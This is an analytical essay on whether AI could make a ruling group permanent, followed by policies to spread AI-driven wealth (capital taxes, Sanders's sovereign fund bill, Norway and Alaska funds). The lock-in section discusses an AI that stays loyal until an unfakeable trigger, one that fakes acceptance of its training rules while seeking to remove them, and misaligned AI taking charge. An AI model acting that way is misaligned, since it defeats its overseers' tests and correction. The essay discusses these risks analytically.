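80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises Caplan's argument that totalitarian regimes have ended either through military defeat or because new leaders relaxed their predecessors' policies. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

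Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that a regime can keep its future leaders loyal by isolating them from the outside world, but then it risks falling behind its rivals. He concluded that the greatest political danger was movement towards world government, because a regime without rivals could isolate its future leaders without that risk.

MacAskill also thinks a single dominant power would remove an important source of change, but he doesn't think permanence requires one. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, several powers could keep what they had indefinitely. Castles and trenches gave defenders such an advantage until better weapons ended it. He suggests the advantage might be permanent between star systems, so whoever claimed them first could keep them.

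New technology has changed which groups and ideas succeed. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the printing press, which helped Protestantism to spread. They expect such changes to stop at "technological maturity", when people or machines have invented every major technology possible. They also think a sufficiently dominant group could be safe earlier, because a new invention would be unlikely to help a weak rival enough to threaten it.

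AI could greatly speed up invention, which would be dangerous for any ruling group. A ruler might face a century's worth of new weapons and ideologies in a few years. MacAskill thinks this danger would give rulers a strong reason to build surveillance and other controls, which they could then keep.

MacAskill expects that permanence could begin with a government securing itself for a limited time. If it had secured itself for 10 years, it might use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". But each period would have to be safer than the last, as well as longer. If the risk of losing power were 10% in every period, the government would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and that chance would keep falling towards zero. If the risk instead halved each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the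 government would have about an 81% chance of surviving forever.

### Preserving goals for millions of years

The most detailed argument that a ruling group could become permanent comes from Finnveden and colleagues. They argue that, once AGI exists, people could build an AI-run institution that would pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. The institution would need to store its goal without errors, carry it out faithfully and defend itself.

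Storage is the easiest part. Suppose a stored digit has a one in a thousand chance of changing in any year. If the institution keeps three copies and repairs them each year by majority vote, the vote fails only when at least two copies change in the same year. The chance of that is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or three in a million. With five copies it is about one in a hundred million. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far apart. An earthquake could destroy five copies in one building as easily as one.

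Even a perfectly preserved text can be ambiguous. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible how it applies to technologies they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing an institution's goal in an AI system. The system could discuss difficult cases at length with the institution's founders, and the institution could consult a fresh copy of it whenever a new dilemma arose. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

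The AI systems would also have to stay committed to the goal. They would need to learn about a changing world, and learning might change what they valued. The institution could regularly reset them to a state it had already tested and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For important decisions, it could give several copies the same evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. If some argument kept corrupting its systems, it could keep them from ever encountering it. An extremely cautious institution might stop all philosophical and technological progress.

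Testing has a serious gap, because a disloyal AI system could behave well until it received a signal its testers could not fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finding those factors may be practically impossible, but the system could check them by multiplying. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising systems more closely when something unprecedented happens, and reading their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. It is uncertain how well reading the computations would work on an AI as capable as a person.

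An institution with overwhelming military and economic power could probably survive nearly any other threat. It could keep spare copies of itself across the planet and use energy sources that don't depend on sunlight, which a large asteroid impact might block for years. Finnveden and colleagues regard alien civilisations as the main exception, but don't expect to meet any for billions of years.

"AGI and Lock-In" calls its arguments about storage and defence solid, but expresses less confidence that AI systems would stay faithful to an institution's goals. It still judges it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal change it wanted to prevent. The paper claims only that this is feasible, and discusses only briefly whether anyone would do it. Its argument also depends heavily on the institution being dominant, because one that banned new technology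 to protect its goals would be an easy target for a rival that hadn't.

### The roulette ball

Nothing in human history has stayed fixed for millions of years, but MacAskill argues that past change doesn't prove change will continue. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. His 2022 book used a similar image, of molten glass that can take many shapes until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, treats the underlying claim, that societies are flexible early and rigid later, as contentious.

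MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball that eventually settles, and he is right that a long period of change can end. But the ball stops because friction slows it and nobody spins the wheel again, while deaths, inventions and wars have kept disrupting history. His argument therefore depends on the claim that AI could end these disruptions, and the analogy gives no independent reason to believe that. History could also settle thousands of years from now, long after today's AI owners had lost their positions, or in a state where power was widely shared.

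Finnveden and colleagues give a more mathematical reason to expect settling. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. With a chance of 0.1% a year, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years and a 99% chance within 5,000. But this assumes that it could never leave. If society enters the state with probability a each year and leaves it with probability b, the fraction of time it spends there in the long run is

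a / (a + b).

If a society's chance of coming under a narrow ruling group (a) and its chance of leaving that state (b) are both 0.1% per period, it spends half its time in that state over the long run. If b is a tenth as large, it spends about 91% of its time there. There is plenty of historical evidence that b was well above zero for past regimes. The evidence is much weaker for a regime whose workers, soldiers and officials are all AI systems, because none has existed. Earlier tools of control, such as writing, gunpowder and secret police, still needed people to use them.

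MacAskill does not think permanence is certain. He expects the range of plausible long-run outcomes, measured by how good they would be, to narrow by about a third this century. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimated a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid improvement in AI driven by AI itself, would begin within ten years.

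### Reasons for doubt

Nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue a chosen goal. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI trained to follow a constitution under threat of modification would treat the rules as outside constraints and pretend to accept them while looking for ways to remove them. This could happen if the AI already had other aims when that training began, but an AI whose aims were created by the training from the start might have no reason to resist.

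Finnveden and colleagues argue that rulers would have an easier alignment problem than AI companies do. Rulers could use AI no more capable than people and spend enormous amounts of time checking it, since a dominant regime need not worry about faster competitors. But if rulers deployed AI widely and alignment failed, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems would most likely end up in charge, leaving neither the rulers nor any other people in power.

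The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal rulers would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he observes that firms and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and that software changes too. The software example is weaker than the others. An old program still contains the same instructions its programmers wrote, and it usually stops being useful because the computers and people around it have changed. An institution's goal could likewise be perfectly preserved but poorly suited to a new world. The institution could avoid this by preventing the world from changing, if it were powerful enough.

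Hanson also finds it easy to imagine many immortal beings competing with one another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes several possible futures, including one in which competitors soon catch up with whoever builds AGI first. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether natural selection would then operate among institutions with conflicting values, leaving their future no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth.

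Whether a ruling group could become permanent depends on how hard it is to conquer another power. If attackers could win, the most aggressive or fastest-growing institutions would tend to replace the others, and a group would stay in power only while it kept up. If defenders nearly always won, each country could have its own permanent rulers, even if countries competed with one another.

### Permanent rulers and permanent rules

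The methods that could keep a dictator in power could also protect a democracy or make some human rights permanent. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a government able to prevent any revolution could still let its people vote it out.

What AI systems enforced would therefore matter as much as how well they enforced it. Three instructions could lead to very different societies.

| Permanent instruction | What could still change | Who might be at the top in 200 years |
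|---|---|---|
| Obey these fifty people | Anything the fifty agree to change | The same fifty people, or their copies |
| Obey whoever wins a free election | Governments, laws and taxes | People nobody could name today |
| Protect all existing property | Governments and most laws, but not large fortunes | Probably the heirs of today's owners |

After full automation, protecting property could keep the same families on top almost as effectively as a law that named them, even though it may look neutral because it singles out no one.

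A permanent right to vote might not be enough either. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AI systems whose preferences people choose, and thinks a future dictator's subjects might support the regime because they were designed to. If such beings could vote, whoever could afford to create the most of them could win every election without breaking any rules. A constitution meant to last would need rules on who can vote and who may design voters.

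MacAskill's book proposed protecting openness by keeping many different values alive and preventing any one country or culture from becoming dominant. Hanson objects that an authority strong enough to do this would be strong enough to impose its own values, and thinks MacAskill overlooks that risk. The risk seems real, though AI systems could enforce limits on such an authority. Mistakes in those limits would be hard to correct, but if the limits were easy to change, the next powerful group could remove them.

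## Proposals to spread ownership and income

The most common objection to spreading ownership is that concentration would hardly matter if the world were rich enough. If robots met every material need, as Ben Thompson imagines, one family could own a million times as much as another and both could still live comfortably.

People who care about relative standing reply that the supply of some goods cannot grow. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. If an ordinary household's income rose tenfold and a rich household's rose a thousandfold, the ordinary household could buy ten times as many manufactured goods but would be less likely than today to afford a house by the sea. This matters little to people who could never have afforded one, but more to people who rent in places that the very rich might come to want.

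The reply based on political power seems much stronger. Abundance makes it cheap to support everyone, but somebody still has to decide to do it, and people whose work nobody needs would have little bargaining power. So even people who accept the abundance objection need a lasting way to get money to everyone.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel's main proposal, taken from Piketty, is a high tax on capital with a rate that rises with wealth. They expect it to slow growth. Growth in rich countries now comes mostly from labour-saving technology, so a country that saves less ends up poorer but grows about as fast in the long run. When machines build machines, saving less also lowers long-run growth. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and its owners save 80% of that, so the economy grows by 16% a year. If the government takes a quarter of the owners' income and the recipients spend it all, growth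 falls to 12%. After twenty years the economy is about half the size it would have been. People without capital would still be much better off with the tax, since they would otherwise have no income.

Capital can also leave. Investors rarely ship a factory abroad, but they can put all their new money elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax on capital, and the investor then reinvests only in the other. The investor will have twice as much there after around a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. Robot factories might even go to international waters or space.

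Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate, which has worked before. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But tax havens stay small today because they have few workers. After full automation, a haven that attracted most of the world's capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

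Albrecht has a different objection, which would apply even if every country charged the same tax. Savers want a certain return after tax, and if they can't get it, they spend their money instead of investing it. Machines then become scarcer, and workers who still use them become less productive. In the formula for the capital share, with σ at 2, depreciation at 10% and savers who want a 4% return after depreciation, capital per worker eventually rises about 59-fold. If the government takes a quarter of that return, machines have to earn 5.3% after depreciation to leave savers their 4%. Capital per worker then rises only 28-fold, and the wage is 25% lower than it would be without the tax. The revenue is about 17% of the untaxed wage, so workers lose even if the government gives them all of it.

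This is a good argument about the long run in an economy that still needs workers. In the short run the machines already exist, so owners bear most of the tax. Owners would also bear more of it if they saved out of habit, whatever the return, as Trammell thinks some very rich people do. Once wages are a tiny part of income, there are almost no wages left for a tax to reduce. Albrecht's case is therefore strongest for the transition, when he thinks training and wage subsidies would still work.

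### Taxing spending, inheritances and land

A flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, avoids much of this cost because it does not penalise saving. Suppose one household in a hundred spends $10 million a year and the others spend $40,000 each. A 20% tax raises about $2.8 million from every hundred households, or $28,000 per household. An ordinary household pays $8,000 and receives $28,000.

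Under a tax on spending, rich households pay nothing on money they reinvest. Trammell and Patel point out that ownership would keep concentrating and, in the limit, concentration would become complete. Higher rates for big spenders would slow this, but the rich could postpone spending until a friendlier government had cut the rates.

Taxes on large inheritances would probably discourage saving less than taxes people pay during their lifetimes. People seem to care less about what their heirs will spend than about what they will spend themselves, and around half of what they leave is money they would have used had they lived longer. Trammell and Patel would also subsidise small inheritances, perhaps starting from a "baby bonus" for every child.

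The estate tax rate needed to stop one group's wealth from pulling ahead depends on the return on capital. If the group saves 80% of its income and everyone else saves 40%, its estates would have to be taxed every thirty years at 44% when capital earns 5%, and at about 88% when capital earns 20%. The state would collect the tax less often if people lived much longer, and never if the rich stopped dying.

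Minimum spending rules would extend to individuals the kind of requirement that American foundations already face. The government would confiscate whatever a person failed to spend, so the rule amounts to a 100% tax on saving above some level, though politicians could avoid calling it a tax. Rich people might meet the requirement by "spending" on things close to investment, such as research. The rule would also do little for people who own nothing, because when a billionaire buys a yacht built by robots, the money goes to the robots' owners.

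Land is a good thing to tax because it cannot shrink or move abroad in response. But if a farmer would pay $40 a year to rent an acre, nobody will want to own that acre once the tax exceeds $40. The revenue therefore cannot be larger than the income from land and other resources, which Trammell and Patel put at no more than 5% of total income. At today's world output, that would be roughly $700 a year per person. Cities can currently raise more because much of the value of urban land comes from being near other people, who are hard to move.

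### Opening private companies to small savers

Governments could instead try to give small savers the returns that large investors get. Trammell and Patel suggest letting some banks invest deposits more freely, with stronger deposit insurance to protect savers. Governments could also make it cheaper for companies to list their shares, or more expensive to stay private.

If the banks' investments failed, taxpayers would pay. The reform would be useful for the middle class, but better access does nothing for people with no savings to invest, whom full automation would hurt most. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

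### Why taxing AI software may not work for long

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare most of these policies in a single model. They define transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. In the model, production needs physical capital, such as robots and chips, and instructions for operating it, which come from people or AI software, and neither input is much use without the other.

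In the model, a company can copy AI software onto any suitable chip, so software soon becomes abundant, and chips and robots become the scarce input. The share of income going to AI software rises at first and then falls towards zero, while the share going to owners of chips and robots rises towards 100%. A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax after the chunks of text that models process, would therefore reduce inequality for a while but eventually raise almost no revenue. The same happens if people remain essential to some tasks, except that workers keep part of the income.

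A tax on physical capital keeps working. If the government taxes capital income at a rate τ and divides the revenue equally, then in the long run

inequality after tax = (1 − τ)² × inequality before tax,

where the measure of inequality is the variance of incomes. Suppose one person receives 10 from capital and another 90. A 50% tax shared equally leaves them with 30 and 70. The gap halves and the variance falls to a quarter.

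Universal basic capital, in which everyone receives shares instead of cash, can produce the same incomes, and unlike the taxes in the model, it also changes who owns the capital. Payments from the shares would grow automatically with the capital, whereas owners who paid a tax would have a reason to lobby for cash payments that rose more slowly. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their shares or buy other people's, or ownership would concentrate again.

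A plan from the AI Futures Project would make companies buy tradable permits before building robots or chips, and the revenue would go to citizens. The permits would have nearly the same effect as a capital tax but would be harder to evade, because companies would pay before they built anything.

The model makes no numerical predictions, and its most striking result follows largely from its assumptions that software grows faster than hardware and that each input earns roughly what it contributes. If one company kept the best AI models to itself, it could charge far more than that, and taxing their use could raise money for much longer. The case against a permanent token tax is therefore weaker if Goldstein and Salib are wrong about competition between AI companies.

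### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the most ambitious American plan for public ownership on 18 June 2026. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robots or large AI models. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving every existing owner's stake. Whenever a company later issued shares to staff or investors, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number.

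The bill would give companies with other businesses 90 days to split off their AI operations. It would also bar any firm engaged in other business from holding an AI company, so Microsoft might have to give up its stake in OpenAI. These rules could do as much as the public stake to separate the newcomers from the older giants.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would choose its members from lists from congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. The commission would cast the fund's votes and appoint company directors, who could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit.

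Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% a year would give each American more than $1,000. Congress would have to approve the payments each year and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead. It is also unclear where the fund would get $350 billion a year in cash, because the bill does not require it to sell shares and fast-growing AI companies tend to reinvest their money. Anthropic was still making an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

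The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee with Sanders as its only sponsor, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, but reported some industry support for the general idea. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

Public opinion seems more favourable. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 69% of 849 adults supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Another 841 were told that the proposal came from Sanders, and 64% of them supported it. News reports, including The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*, gave the 69% figure as the result for all 1,690 adults. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 82% of Democrats and 59% of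 Republicans were in favour when Sanders was not named. Republican support was 48% when he was named.

Only 21% strongly supported the version without his name. The question did not offer a "no opinion" option or mention what existing shareholders would lose. The poll is decent evidence that the idea appeals to voters in both parties, but weak evidence that they would still back it after a long campaign against it.

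### Objections to public ownership

An essay on Schneier on Security, *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), shares Sanders's goals but argues that public ownership would give the government the same interests as the companies. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, so would the public's stake, and the fund's managers would favour selling more chips as much as any private investor would. The government would also have a reason to weaken regulation and suppress competition. The bill tries to prevent this by giving the commission goals other than profit, but voters whose yearly payments depend on share prices may not want the commission to pursue them.

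Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would never want AI companies to fail. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue them but does not forbid using other public money. Other critics told The Center Square that the plan would handicap American companies and drive them offshore. The bill would still treat a company that moved abroad as American if its former shareholders owned most of it. That might stop existing companies from leaving, but it would not stop founders from starting new ones abroad.

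Some of these problems already exist without the bill. The federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during President Trump's second term, according to a count by the libertarian Cato Institute reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato's Tad DeHaven compared the government to a referee who owns part of the teams. Fortune (2026) noted that Congress did not approve the programme and that income from the shares goes back to the government with no specific purpose. Sanders's bill would at least set rules for voting the shares and spending the money.

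### Norway and Alaska

Norway's oil fund avoids much of the conflict between owning companies and regulating them because it invests only abroad. It owns small stakes in thousands of companies and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year through the ordinary budget, so citizens receive public services instead of cheques. A fund that held half of each large American AI company would be far less diversified, and its owner would also regulate those companies.

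Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built from oil money. The fund holds over $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payments. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

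Alaska's fund holds about $120,000 per resident. Sanders's $7 trillion would be about $20,000 per American, so the payments could not replace wages unless AI companies became many times more valuable. Both oil funds started with money from a resource that the state already owned or had a right to tax, whereas Sanders would take shares from private investors. He justifies this by arguing that AI companies built their products on humanity's collective writing and art.

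### Widely held companies and voluntary pledges

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2025 that shareholders around the world should be able to invest in the companies that build advanced AI. As Trammell and Patel summarise his proposal, countries at the frontier would merge their AI efforts into one or a few enormous listed companies and regulate them like utilities. A utility regulator typically lets a company earn a set return on the money it has invested. With $1 trillion invested and an allowed return of 8%, a company could make $80 billion a year, and further gains would go to customers through lower prices.

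Merging the AI companies and selling shares openly would let people in countries without AI companies own part of the industry, which a purely American fund would not. But an open share sale mostly reaches people with money, and the richest 1% already own more than half of the publicly traded shares that American households hold. The merger would also remove the competition that has so far kept prices down, so customers would depend heavily on the regulator.

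OpenAI has proposed a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has proposed sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was considering offering the government 5% of the company and suggesting that other leading AI companies do the same. At the valuations behind Sanders's estimate, 5% of all the companies his bill covers would be worth $700 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $100 a year.

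The Trump administration is also interested in spreading ownership of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use AI shares to fund Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. This proposal resembles Trammell and Patel's baby bonus.

Voluntary promises are easier to make and to drop than laws. OpenAI, for example, dropped its cap on investors' returns in 2025. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away wealth, but they would choose who received it.

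### Three tests

The proposals differ most in whether they spread control as well as income, and in how easily a later government could reverse them.

| Proposal | Does it spread income? | Does it spread control? | Can the next government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive capital tax | Yes | Only if the state hands out capital instead of cash | Yes, by cutting the rate |
| Consumption tax with equal payments | Yes | No | Yes, in one budget |
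| Inheritance tax with grants to children | Yes, slowly | Somewhat | Yes, but families keep past grants |
| Minimum spending rules | Hardly | No, but they slow concentration | Yes |
| Small-investor access | Only to people with savings | A little | Partly, since people keep the shares they bought |
| Land and resource taxes | Yes, up to about 5% of income | No | Yes |
| Sanders's fund | Yes, if Congress approves payments | It gives half the votes to seven commissioners | Yes, by selling the shares |
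| Bostrom's regulated companies | To shareholders and customers | Thinly, among shareholders | It could drop the regulation more easily than the shareholders |
| Universal basic capital | Yes | Yes, if the holders can vote | With difficulty, since everyone would lose |
| Company pledges | As the donors choose | No | The donors can drop them themselves |

Taxes and payments do best on the first test but badly on the other two. Trammell and Patel argue that a society that cared only about income could let the state own all the capital, have AI managers compete to run it, and pay everyone an equal share. They favor keeping private property because it spreads power.

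Giving people shares spreads power only while they keep them. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's industry. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would stop families from selling shares in an emergency, so voters might press the government to lift the ban.

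Governments can take even assets held in people's own names. In 2008 Argentina's government took over its citizens' private pension accounts and moved the money into the state system, with the approval of the elected congress.
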